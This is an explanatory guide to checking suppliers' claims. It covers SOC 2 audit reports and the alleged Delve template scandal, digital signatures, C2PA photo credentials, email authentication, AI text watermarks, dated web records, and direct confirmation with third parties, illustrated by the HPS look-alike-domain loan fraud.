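A report has four main parts: the auditor's opinion, a signed statement by the company's managers that their account is accurate, the company's description of its systems, and a long table listing each control with the auditor's test and its result. The company may write the description and the list of controls, but the auditor must write the opinion, the tests and the results, because otherwise the reader is relying only on the company's claims.

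Buyers like SOC 2 reports because they can't send inspectors to every software company they use. According to *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026), corporate purchasing teams demand the report and move on once they have it. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so he has an interest in buyers doing more checks. A software company can show the same report to every customer, so it can spread the cost of a bad one across all the deals the report helps win, as with fake reviews.

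Dozens of software vendors now help companies collect the evidence for a SOC 2 audit, and some promise to finish in weeks or even hours. Most can't sign the report, so they refer clients to accounting firms. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) described how this puts pressure on auditors to cut corners. In it, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, complained of template reports that differed only in the client's logo. The article appeared on February 1, seven weeks before a scandal made the problem widely known.

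### The Delve allegations

Delve was one of these vendors. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build it, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million. In late December 2025, an email warned hundreds of its clients that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports was public. The email also alleged that Delve was writing the reports itself.

In *Delve*, published that March, DeepDelver (2026) analyzed the leaked files. The anonymous writer, who works for a company that received the email, had help from people at other clients. The files included 494 SOC 2 reports. The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, as did a nonsensical sentence that listed "networking devices, virtual servers, etc." as parts of a cloud system. An ungrammatical sentence appeared in 492.

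The search shows only that the reports share certain sentences, though Chio calls the reports nearly identical. The three sentences come from the part of each report that describes the company's systems, where some standard wording is normal. The one report without the shared sentence about security software came from a company that had written its own description. According to DeepDelver, even that report had the same controls and auditor's conclusions as the others.

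The test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, and in all of these, four controls went untested because the event that would trigger them had supposedly never happened. According to the reports, no client had suffered a security incident, changed its key staff or lost a customer. The fourth control concerned insurance, but the result beside it was about the absence of cyber incidents. The sentence about security incidents was also missing the same word in all 259 reports ("because there no security incidents").

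A start-up might well go three months without a breach. But suppose that each client had a 95% chance of losing no customers in the period, which is generous for young software companies. The chance that all 259 lost none is

0.95^259 ≈ 1 in 590,000

so somebody almost certainly copied the result from one report to the next.

Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results before the client had supplied a signature, a company description or a network diagram. In others, the client's name was a string of random letters that also appeared in the spreadsheet, which suggests that a program had filled in a template from the spreadsheet's rows. DeepDelver alleges much more, including invented board minutes, false staff training records, and audit firms in India that used American mailbox addresses and signed whatever they received. Virtual offices are common among honest small firms,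 so the addresses alone are weak evidence.

### What Delve answered

Kaushik told clients by email that the warning was AI-generated and its claims were false, according to the copy that DeepDelver reproduces. He admitted that a document with links to draft reports had become public through human error, but insisted that the clients' audits were valid. Even if AI did write the warning, that wouldn't show that its claims were false.

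After the March post, Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve also disputed that it steered clients to a few audit firms, and said that customers could choose their own. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, quotes an April 3 video in which the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". In the same article, Kaushik accuses the posts' writer of fabricating claims and taking data out of context.

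The dispute is about what happened between the draft and the signature. An auditor could start from a template full of placeholder results, test the controls, and replace any that turned out to be wrong. DeepDelver compared drafts with the final reports on clients' websites and found no difference except the signature. DeepDelver gives two companies as examples and claims the same is true of all of them. A word-for-word match doesn't prove that nobody tested the controls, but it is hard to believe that testing never changed a line. The auditors' working papers would settle the matter, but outsiders can't see them.

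| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Delve exposed links to draft reports | Admitted in the chief executive's email, as DeepDelver reproduces it |
| The leaked reports share text | Open to checking in the leaked files, and Delve puts the similarities down to templates |
| Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before any evidence arrived | Alleged and denied, with support from the unfinished drafts |
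| Audit firms signed without testing | Alleged and denied |
| Delve supplied invented evidence | Alleged by anonymous clients and denied |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory | Reported by The Tech, though Kocalar called it "parting ways" |

Inc. reported that several well-known clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to rival vendors. In late May, Chio still described the allegations as unproven. He also noted that at least one listed company had reportedly cited a Delve report in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

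The case is poor evidence about AI forgery. Delve advertised AI, but DeepDelver says the product contained hardly any, and the alleged method needs only a spreadsheet and a template. If a language model had reworded each report, a search for shared sentences would have found nothing. Varying the results convincingly would be harder, because if a report mentions a breach or a departed manager, a reader can check that against what happened at the company.

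### How the accounting profession responded

The AICPA posted a notice that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. In *System and Organization Controls*, it promises to act against members found to have broken the standards, skipped peer review or worked without a licence. It can discipline its members, but American states issue the licences, so it refers other cases to the state boards of accountancy.

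In peer review, an outside accountant examines a sample of a firm's work. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires a review every three years, and reviewers must include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. But a single report made from a template may look normal, and the reviewer can see the copying only by comparing it with another report.

The institute addressed this in an alert to reviewers in May 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that checking one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. Reviewers should ask how the firm uses outside software and whether it finishes audits implausibly fast. If they see warning signs, they should compare several SOC 2 audits, often about five, from different partners with one another and with the previous year's. Audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, not designed around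 each client's risks, count as "nonconforming", meaning they fall materially short of professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review finished work.

From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also lists the hours spent on an audit as a risk factor. Hours are worth checking because software can vary the wording of a hundred reports, but two accountants still wouldn't have had time to test a hundred companies.

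The institute also warned auditors about contracts in which a software vendor sells the audit as part of a package, sets the audit's fee or deadline, or charges the auditor for access to evidence (Journal of Accountancy, *SOC engagements*, 2026). Such terms can compromise an auditor's independence even if every test is real. Advertising a guaranteed clean result may also break the ethics code.

Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) argues that the problem is enforcement. Probo, a competitor of Delve, claims that people have repeatedly reported firms that sign meaningless reports and that none has faced serious discipline. The AICPA's measures do rely largely on the existing peer review system, and came after the scandal.

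Regulators have more power over the audits of listed companies. Beyoud, Weinstein and White (2024), in *Trump Media's accounting firm accused of massive fraud*, report on BF Borgers, which the SEC called a "sham audit mill". The SEC found that its staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and stop auditing listed companies. No government agency routinely inspects SOC 2 audits in the same way. (Auditors of company accounts also write directly to banks and customers, which a later section covers.)

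### Checking a SOC 2 report

Suppose the company offering to host the wholesaler's customer list sends a SOC 2 report. The wholesaler should check the audit firm first, because it can do that without the company's help. State boards of accountancy publish lists of licensed firms. The licence should be current, and its number should belong to the firm named on the cover. DeepDelver describes a leaked draft with one audit firm's name on the cover and another's licence number under the opinion.

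The wholesaler should next look up the firm's latest peer review, which can end in a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. The AICPA puts many results online. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) collected 24,041 AICPA records for a rival of Delve and identified 261 firms that do SOC 2 audits. But a state oversight committee found that the public data wasn't timely and was sometimes wrong, according to the New York State Education Department's *2025 Peer Review Oversight Committee Report* (2026). If the online record is missing or old, the wholesaler should ask the firm for its latest peer review report.

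A firm that describes itself as "enrolled" in peer review may never have been reviewed. Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that the first review is ordinarily due 18 months after enrolment. That is reasonable for an honest new firm, but people who want to avoid scrutiny could close one firm and open another before the review is due.

Comparing reports from the same auditor is the best test for copying. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so an outsider can't easily collect several. A large bank may already have dozens in its files, and the wholesaler could ask the audit firm for a sample with the client's details removed. The reader should ignore the standard language of the opinion and compare the tests, sample sizes and results. A shared typing mistake in the results is especially informative. Differences in wording are less reassuring than they used to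 be, because AI can vary the wording of reports just as it can with reviews.

The wholesaler should spend more time on the table of tests than on the opinion, and check that the tests cover everything the company claims. DeepDelver describes a report that listed all five areas a SOC 2 audit can include (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy) as covered, though the only tests in it concerned security. The table should also show what the auditor did for each test. "Asked the manager" is much weaker than "inspected the records of 25 departed employees", because the manager may be mistaken or lying.

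The size of the sample determines what a clean result is worth. If a control fails in a fraction *f* of cases and the auditor picks *n* cases at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Cases tested | Chance of finding a failure if 10% of cases fail | Chance if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 25 | 93% | 40% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 70% |

A company that leaves one in ten departed employees' passwords active could therefore still pass a check of five departed employees. It would be unlikely to pass a check of 25, provided the auditor chose them from a complete list. If the company chose them, the table doesn't apply.

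The wholesaler should also ask who picked the audit firm and who set its fee. DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2. It later paid $6,000 for SOC 2, a second security certificate and a promised 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the audits had been free, that would have been only $30 an hour for the test. DeepDelver says the company got only an automated scan.

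Finally, the wholesaler can ask for a document the report mentions, such as the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. According to DeepDelver, many large buyers never opened the company's SOC 2 report, but those that asked for the documents behind it exposed the problem. The company couldn't answer their questions honestly without risking the sales, and it lost several deals.

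## Using signatures, watermarks and dated records to establish origin

A forger can type an audit firm's name and licence number onto a report in seconds, but can't easily produce the firm's digital signature. A digital signature is one kind of provenance signal, which is a mark or record of a file's origin. Provenance signals can show who made a file, where it was made, when it existed and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether its contents are true.

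If the camera supplier signs a letter claiming to have 5,000 cameras in stock, the signature proves only that the supplier made the claim. A statement signed by the supplier's bank is stronger evidence, because the wholesaler has the bank's word for the balance even if the supplier forwarded the file.

### How software checks a digital signature

A digital signature is the result of a calculation, not an image of a handwritten signature. A bank that signs documents this way holds a private key, a very long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but making one requires the private key.

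1. The bank's software calculates a hash of the statement, a short code that changes completely if one character of the file changes.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to make the signature, and attaches the signature to the file.
3. The wholesaler's PDF reader calculates the hash again from the file it received.
4. The reader uses the public key to test whether the signature matches this hash. If somebody has changed a balance of £4,000 to £40,000, it won't match.
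5. The reader examines the certificate attached to the signature, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the public key belongs to the bank. The authority must be on the reader's list of trusted ones, and must not have revoked the certificate.
6. The wholesaler reads the signer's name.

Software can check that a signature is valid, but a person has to check whose it is, and people tend to skip that step. A supplier that edits its bank statement can sign the new version with its own key and certificate. The software will correctly show a valid signature, but it belongs to the supplier, not the bank.

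The date on a signature needs to be checked separately, because it may come from the clock on the signer's computer. For firmer proof, the signer can have an independent time-stamp authority sign the file's hash together with the time, which shows that the file existed by then.

A missing signature is stronger evidence of a fake if the bank signs most of its statements. If every fake lacks a signature, the likelihood ratio of an unsigned statement is the share of genuine suppliers who would send one. Suppose the bank signs every statement, but 5% of genuine suppliers send a scan or screenshot, which loses the signature. The ratio is then 0.05, and odds of 9 to 1 that the supplier is genuine fall to 0.45 to 1. If the bank signs only a tenth of its statements, the ratio is at least 0.9 and the missing signature is almost no evidence of a fake. The wholesaler should therefore check the bank's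 website to see whether it signs statements and, if it does, ask the supplier for the original file.

### Signed photographs

Cameras, phones and AI tools can digitally sign pictures. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that calls its signed records Content Credentials. According to C2PA, each record contains hashes of the picture and of the information about its origin, so if either is changed, it no longer matches its hash.

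Adoption of the standard is growing. Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*), and Google's Pixel 10 phone has it built in (Wondrasek, 2026, *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*). TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026. But most pictures from a small supplier still won't have a credential.

In the early system, a company also needed to do little more than email in its certificate to join the interim list of trusted signers, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*. C2PA froze that list on January 1, 2026, and new signatures now count as fully trusted only if they come from products that have passed its conformance programme. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that the programme also covers the tools that read credentials and the authorities that issue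 certificates. But pictures signed under the old list stay valid under the old rules, so a checker should look at which list a signature relies on.

In the best-known failure, in September 2025, photographer Adam Horshack used a flaw in the Nikon Z6 III's multiple exposure mode to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane (PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025)). The cryptography worked as designed, but the camera signed a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Some checking sites still accepted the false pictures, heise online's *Photo news* reported, so revoking a certificate protects only people whose software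 checks for revocations.

A forger can stage a picture instead of exploiting a flaw like Nikon's. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of a printed picture or of someone else's warehouse. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that the C2PA standard isn't intended to determine directly whether content is trustworthy. The report also warns that people could lose control of personal information, which gives honest photographers a reason to leave credentials off.

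Signed pictures are still useful if the wholesaler chooses what goes in them. It could ask the supplier to take a new photograph of the cameras within the hour, beside a handwritten number the wholesaler has just made up, using a phone that attaches credentials. A sham supplier would need real cameras or a convincing staged scene in that time. This is weaker evidence than a visit, but much cheaper.

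### Signed company credentials

Companies can have signed credentials too. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one company worldwide and links to a public record of its name, address and registration. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system, and its report *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) counted more than 3.1 million active codes on June 30, 2026. The overall renewal rate was only 57.1%. Issuers recheck a company's details at renewal, so the wholesaler should look at the renewal date as well as the code.

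An LEI is public, so a sham company can copy a real company's code onto its letterhead. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is meant to prevent this. GLEIF authorises certain issuers, an issuer signs a credential for the company, and the company can have credentials signed for the people who act for it. NordLEI's *Global vLEI requalified as QVI under new identity* describes this as cryptographic proof of both the entity and the person's role. If the supplier's sales director signs a contract with her credential, the wholesaler can confirm that the company exists and has given her that role, but not that it owns any cameras.

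Few suppliers are likely to have a vLEI. According to A-Team Insight, about 580 million private companies have a D-U-N-S number, an older identifier from the business data firm Dun & Bradstreet. That is nearly 190 for every LEI. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* lists wider use of the LEI and vLEI as a goal of its five-year strategy. The vLEI has had at least one serious trial, a European Banking Authority pilot in 2024 and 2025. A bank dealing with large companies may soon be able to ask for one, but the wholesaler can't treat a camera dealer's lack of one as a warning sign.

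### What an authenticated email proves

Businesses already use another kind of signature, usually without noticing. When an email arrives, the receiving system runs up to three checks on the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

- SPF checks whether the server that sent the message is on a list that the domain's owner has published.
- DKIM checks a digital signature against a public key that the domain's owner has published.
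- DMARC checks that at least one of the first two passed for the same domain that the reader sees in the "From" line.

Passing the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks proves that an email came from somebody who controls the domain in the "From" line or a mailbox on it. The checks stop a stranger from using a real company's exact address there, provided the company has told receiving systems to reject messages that fail.

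Email authentication checks don't catch a domain that resembles the company's. Bussieres (2026), in *How do lookalike domains bypass DMARC?*, gives the example of "examp1e", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The owner of the look-alike publishes its own server list and key, so email sent from that domain passes the checks, and the reader mistakes this for proof that it came from "example".

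IRONSCALES's *Lookalike Domain With Full Authentication Sends a Zero-Payload Trust-Building Email* describes a message from a lookalike domain that passed DKIM and DMARC. According to the company's *Best of the Worst*, this takes a twenty-dollar domain and an afternoon of setup. One of the five hostile emails described there came from a hijacked account at a British school, so even the domain was genuine. IRONSCALES sells email security, but the argument doesn't depend on its word, because DKIM and DMARC were never designed to judge whether a sender is honest.

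A look-alike domain with mail records can also receive email, so its owner can correspond with anyone who believes the first message. CircleID's *Fake Domains, Real Damage* reports that 40% of the domains resembling well-known brands but owned by someone else had mail records in 2025, down from 42% the year before. Some of these owners will be honest firms with similar names.

For the wholesaler, the danger is a trade reference that seems to come from a well-known retailer. It should compare the domain, character by character, with the one on an old invoice or in a trade directory. It should not compare it with the link in the email. (A later section covers a loan fraud that depended on look-alike domains.)

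### Watermarks in AI output

Bank signatures and camera credentials must be hard to forge because fraudsters benefit from having them. Fraudsters also benefit from removing watermarks that show content was made with AI, and preventing that is much harder, especially in text.

A language model writes one token at a time, and often several next tokens would work equally well. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains that a watermarking system influences those choices to leave a pattern. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works*, Anthropic's version uses a secret key to influence which of the natural options Claude picks, and it adds no hidden characters.

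Anthropic's design may differ, but a simple textbook watermark works as follows. At each point in the text, the secret key is used to divide all tokens into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and the division changes with the preceding words. When the choice between tokens is close, the model tends to pick from the favoured half. A detector with the same key repeats the divisions and counts the favoured tokens.

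Text written by a person, or by a model without the watermark, has about 50% favoured tokens by chance. If a marked text of 200 tokens has 130 favoured tokens, that is close to proof of the watermark, because fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would score so high. A customer review of 50 tokens with the same share would have about 33, and roughly one in 60 unmarked reviews would match that. If the camera supplier's 300 reviews were all written by hand, about five would still score high enough to look marked.

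Watermark detection makes fewer mistakes on long texts than the style-based detectors covered earlier, but it works only for whoever has the key. As of August, Anthropic had promised a way for outsiders to check for its watermark but had not released one, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*. The EU's code of practice restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because detection is less reliable there, according to the law firm PLMJ. For now, the wholesaler probably can't run the test.

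Even with a watermark detector, a reader learns little from a clean result. The text may come from a person, an older model, another company's model, or an openly downloadable model whose user never switched a watermark on. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) reports that heavy rewriting, mixing with other text and short length can all hide a watermark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters of the EU code set the threshold for very short texts at 200 tokens. Most customer reviews are shorter than that.

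A watermark proves little about who wrote a text. Axios notes that Claude may leave a watermark in human writing that it only proofread or translated, so an honest foreign supplier's letters could easily have one. The watermark also doesn't identify a person or a conversation, so it can't show that one party wrote two reviews.

Suppose a specialist finds a watermark in the references of 20% of genuine suppliers and 25% of sham ones. If the odds that a supplier is genuine start at 9 to 1, finding no watermark raises them to only 9.6 to 1 (a likelihood ratio of 80 / 75, or about 1.07). Finding one lowers them to 7.2 to 1 (a ratio of 0.8).

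A mark in a photograph is far more useful, because a generated picture of a warehouse is false evidence no matter who sends it. If the mark shows that AI created the whole picture, the wholesaler can reject it without further checks. If AI only altered the picture, the supplier may just have brightened a dark room, so the wholesaler should ask for the original.

### What the law requires AI companies to mark

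The European Union and California both now require AI companies to mark their output, but not the same output.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must mark | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Who must do it | Providers of generative AI systems | Anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in the state, with a few exemptions |
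| Start date | August 2, 2026 for new systems and December 2, 2026 for older ones | August 2, 2026, with wider coverage from September 30 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

The European duty is in Article 50(2) of the AI Act. It was originally due to apply to everyone from August 2, but a late amendment gave systems already on the market four more months (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that this grace period ended this week and gives the size of the fines.

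The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content but lets companies choose the method. The European Commission published a voluntary code in June that combines signed metadata with hidden watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 companies have committed to the EU framework, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*. Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide, so the rules already affect text written and read outside Europe.

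California's AI Transparency Act originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that an amendment signed on September 30 removed that threshold. The hidden mark required by the Act must record the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, and whether the system created or altered the content. As far as is technically feasible, the mark must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes the penalties.

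The most useful requirement for a checker is that each provider offer a free tool that detects its own marks. The wholesaler can upload the supplier's warehouse photograph to the big AI companies' tools in a few minutes. A positive result is strong evidence that the picture came from that company's AI. If none of the tools finds a mark, the wholesaler has ruled out only an unaltered picture from those companies' recent systems.

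Pictures often lose their signed metadata when people upload them. From January 1, 2027, a California act reproduced by CalMatters (2026) requires large online platforms to show users this information and bars them from knowingly removing it. The act defines these platforms as social media, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. It does not list marketplaces or review sites, where a sham business would post its product photographs.

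These laws don't bind forgers the way they bind AI companies. A forger who wants an unmarked fake can choose a provider that ignores the rules, so checking for marks will mostly catch forgers who are careless or don't know the marks exist. The check is still worth doing because it takes little effort and some forgers are careless.

### Records with dates that the supplier didn't choose

A signature can date a file only if someone signed it at the time. Checking a company's past depends on records that other parties were already keeping for their own purposes.

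A domain's registry records when someone first registered it, and anyone can look up the date for free, although some national registries don't publish it. A secure website also needs a certificate, and the main browsers require the authorities that issue them to publish new ones in public logs where nobody can delete or backdate an entry. Searching these logs for the supplier's domain gives a list of dates on which somebody was running, or at least setting up, a site there.

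Web archives keep the content too. The largest, the Internet Archive, has copies of web pages going back to 1996, each marked with the date it was saved. These copies can help establish when a news article or claim first appeared, because a publisher can backdate its own page but not the archive's copy. Coverage is patchy, especially for small firms, and an archived page sometimes mixes parts saved on different days. Site owners can also ask the archive to remove their pages.

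Printed trade directories, old phone books and licensed news databases are slower to search than the open web, and some cost money, though a public library may have them. To fake an entry in a 2014 trade directory, a forger would have to replace the copies on library shelves. News databases keep articles as the publisher delivered them, so a checker can compare the database copy with the current version on the website.

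All of these records prove a date, but whether they prove anything else depends on how hard the content was to produce at the time. If an archive saved a page with 200 detailed camera listings in 2016, somebody had to write them by hand, ten years before the offer to the wholesaler. Hardly any fraudsters plan that far ahead, and nobody can create a 2016 record now. A page saved in 2025 proves only that the site had that content in 2025, when a model could have written it in an hour. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a sensible dividing line, though careful investigators will treat the following year or so as a transition.

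At IRONSCALES's figure of $20 a year, registering a domain and keeping it for three years costs only about $60. Domain age alone will therefore be weaker evidence each year, as more shams use domains registered in advance.

### Old domains for sale and honest new firms

A sham firm can get an old domain faster by buying one than by waiting for a new one to age. If the owner sells a domain before its registration ends, the buyer keeps the original registration date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of genuine firms and 10% of shams have a domain more than five years old. The likelihood ratio in favor of a firm with such a domain being genuine is then 7. If buying old domains becomes routine and 35% of shams have one, the ratio drops to 2.

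The buyer of an old domain also gets its history, which is harder to adapt. Suppose the camera supplier's website claims 15 years in the trade, and its domain does date from 2011. The archive's copies from 2012 to 2019 are all about a gardening club. There are no copies or certificates from 2020 to 2025, and the camera shop first appears in March 2026. The wholesaler can find this in ten minutes. An honest firm may buy an old domain because it likes the name, but it would have no reason to claim 15 years of trading.

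A checker should therefore look for continuity, meaning the same trade, company name and address in records from several years. If half of genuine firms have this and only 2% of shams do, finding it multiplies the odds that the supplier is genuine by 25, from 9 to 1 to 225 to 1. Shams can still get continuity by buying an established camera company with its website, though this costs far more. The wholesaler should therefore also ask who owns the company now and when they took over.

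Judging suppliers by the age of their records penalizes honest new firms. Suppose that 15% of genuine suppliers and 60% of shams have a domain less than a year old. A new domain then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which lowers the odds that a supplier is genuine from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1. Out of every thousand suppliers, a wholesaler that refuses all those with new domains avoids 60 shams but turns away 135 genuine firms. Those firms can do nothing to improve their records, because they don't have a history yet.

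The problem will grow, because every year a larger share of genuine firms will have started after 2022. A checker can partly address it by looking at the people behind the company. A director who ran a camera shop from 2008 to 2021 may appear in old trade directories, newspaper stories and company filings even if the new company appears nowhere. The wholesaler then has to confirm that the person making the offer is that director and not somebody using the name.

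### Each signal compared

| Signal | What it proves | How it is defeated | What its absence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature on a document | The named signer signed this exact file | The sham signs the file itself and the checker doesn't read the name, or somebody steals the key | A lot if the issuer signs everything, otherwise little |
| C2PA credential on a photograph | A particular device or program signed this picture and its history | Staged scenes, flaws in the device, revoked certificates that checkers still accept | Almost nothing, since most pictures have none |
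| vLEI | The company exists and the person holds a stated role in it | A real company with false claims, or a misused key | Nothing for a small firm |
| Email authentication | The message came from somebody with access to this domain | A look-alike domain or a hijacked account | A failure is a warning, though badly configured honest firms fail too |
| AI watermark in text | A marked model wrote or processed the text | Rewriting, short texts, models without a mark | Almost nothing |
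| AI mark in an image | A marked system created or altered the picture | Removal, or a system without a mark | Very little |
| Domain registration date | The domain has existed since then | Buying an old domain, or waiting | A recent date is a warning that also fits honest new firms |
| Certificate logs | Somebody was setting up a secure site on those dates | Automatic renewal on an otherwise empty site | Gaps suggest that the domain was out of use |
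| Web archive copy | The page had this content on that date | Buying the domain with its history, or content made cheaply after 2022 | Little, because archives miss many small sites |
| Old directory or news database | A publisher printed this at the time | Buying the company, or using a real person's name | Little for a small firm, nothing for a new one |

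## Confirming claims directly with third parties

Few small suppliers send documents with a useful digital signature, so the camera wholesaler usually has to ask the bank or the customer whether a bank statement or reference is real. Confirmation at source means asking them directly, through contact details that the counterparty did not supply. Even a forger who can produce a perfect statement has no control over what a bank clerk sees on the bank's own system.

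Suppose the supplier sends a glowing reference from a retailer in Utrecht. The wholesaler should check it like this:

1. Choose what to confirm. The supplier picked the Utrecht retailer, so the wholesaler should also ask for a list of everyone who bought cameras in the past six months and pick two or three names from it.
2. Find the contact details somewhere the supplier can't change them, such as a company register, an old trade directory or a website the wholesaler found for itself. The phone number on the reference doesn't count.
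3. Ask an open question. "What did you buy from this firm in September, and when did it arrive?" is better than "Did you buy 200 cameras?", because a busy clerk can say yes to the second without looking anything up.
4. Receive the reply directly and log it, with the time, the person's name and job, and the address or number it came from. A reply that the supplier passes on is evidence from the supplier.
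5. Follow up on silence. Try again by another route after a day or two, then try another customer. No answer doesn't mean yes.

Some invented figures illustrate how much independent contact matters. Suppose 80% of genuine suppliers and 60% of shams can send a good reference. A good reference then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, and raises the odds that the supplier is genuine from 9:1 to only 12:1. Now suppose the wholesaler instead reaches a customer independently, and that 70% of genuine suppliers' customers would confirm the sale, but only 3% of shams have an accomplice who would. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of about 23, and raises the odds from 9:1 to 210:1.

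If nobody answers, the odds that the supplier is genuine fall to about 2.8 to 1, too low for the deal. But 30% of genuine suppliers would also get no confirmation, so a wholesaler that stopped after asking one customer would turn away 270 honest firms per thousand suppliers. Asking a second customer cuts that to 81 if the customers answer independently. At most 6% of shams would get at least one confirmation from the two customers, so the odds after one confirmation would still be at least 135 to 1.

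Banks are harder to ask, because they won't discuss a supplier's account unless the supplier authorises it. An honest supplier may refuse to do that for a £30,000 order, so a refusal is only a mild warning.

### What auditors must do

American auditors have had to confirm what customers owe since 1939. The year before, investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including stock in Canadian warehouses that didn't exist. Its auditors had relied on the company's papers, which was normal practice at the time.

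The PCAOB's current standard on confirmations, AS 2310, applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. For cash held by third parties, auditors must either get a confirmation or directly view the records of a knowledgeable outside source, for example by looking at the account on the bank's own system. The same applies to receivables, the money customers owe, though auditors may use other tests if neither method is feasible.

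The auditor has to choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies, and can't leave any of this to the company's internal auditors. A letter that asks the customer to respond only if the figure is wrong isn't enough evidence by itself, because the auditor can't tell customers who agree from those who threw the letter away.

If the company instead passes on a file from its bank, the PCAOB's newer rule on electronic information applies (described at the start). For most companies, that rule will first apply to their 2026 accounts.

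Written rules don't guarantee careful work, and Wirecard is a good example. The German payments company collapsed, and the €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Philippine bank accounts did not exist. Fortune (2020) then interviewed Brian Fox, founder of the electronic service Confirmation. Fox, who had a service to sell, said that auditors must check both the balance and the authority of the person who replies, but "very rarely" do. He also warned that a request can reach a bank employee who is part of the fraud.

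Thomson Reuters' *The case for audit confirmations*, a promotional article, opens with an auditor still at work at 2 a.m., 72 hours before the deadline, with three confirmation requests unanswered for two weeks. An auditor under that pressure will be tempted to ask the client to chase the replies, which would give the client control of them.

### The HPS loans

In September 2020, HPS Investment Partners, a private lender now part of the asset manager BlackRock, began lending to companies owned by Bankim Brahmbhatt. He had founded his telecoms group in 1989 and had appeared in industry rankings, according to Wireless Estimator's *The great telecom invoice factoring illusion*, so he was not an obvious fraud risk.

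The loans grew to about $385 million in early 2021 and $430 million by August 2024, and the French bank BNP Paribas funded nearly half, according to The Week's *How did Indian-origin Bankim Brahmbhatt allegedly defraud BlackRock of $500 million?*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The collateral was money that T-Mobile, Telstra and other telecoms companies supposedly owed Brahmbhatt's firms, and the lenders expected to collect it from those companies if he failed to repay.

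HPS hired the accounting firm Deloitte to contact randomly selected customers about their invoices, and later appointed a second firm, CBIZ, to audit the assets every year, according to International Business Times UK. Because these checks were for a lender, the firms' duties would have depended largely on their contracts with HPS.

In July 2025, an HPS employee noticed something wrong with the email addresses that customers had used to verify invoices. HPS and other lenders sued a telecoms executive in New York the next month. Their complaint, as summarised in Nicholson's *BlackRock's HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud*, alleges that emails confirming more than $26 million in receivables came from domains made to look like those of real telecoms companies, including belgacomics.com. The Belgian company BICS, whose real domain is bics.com, called the emails a "confirmed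 fraud attempt".

BICS was once called Belgacom ICS, so the false address could have looked right even to somebody who knew the industry. Checking it against an independently found website would still have taken about a minute.

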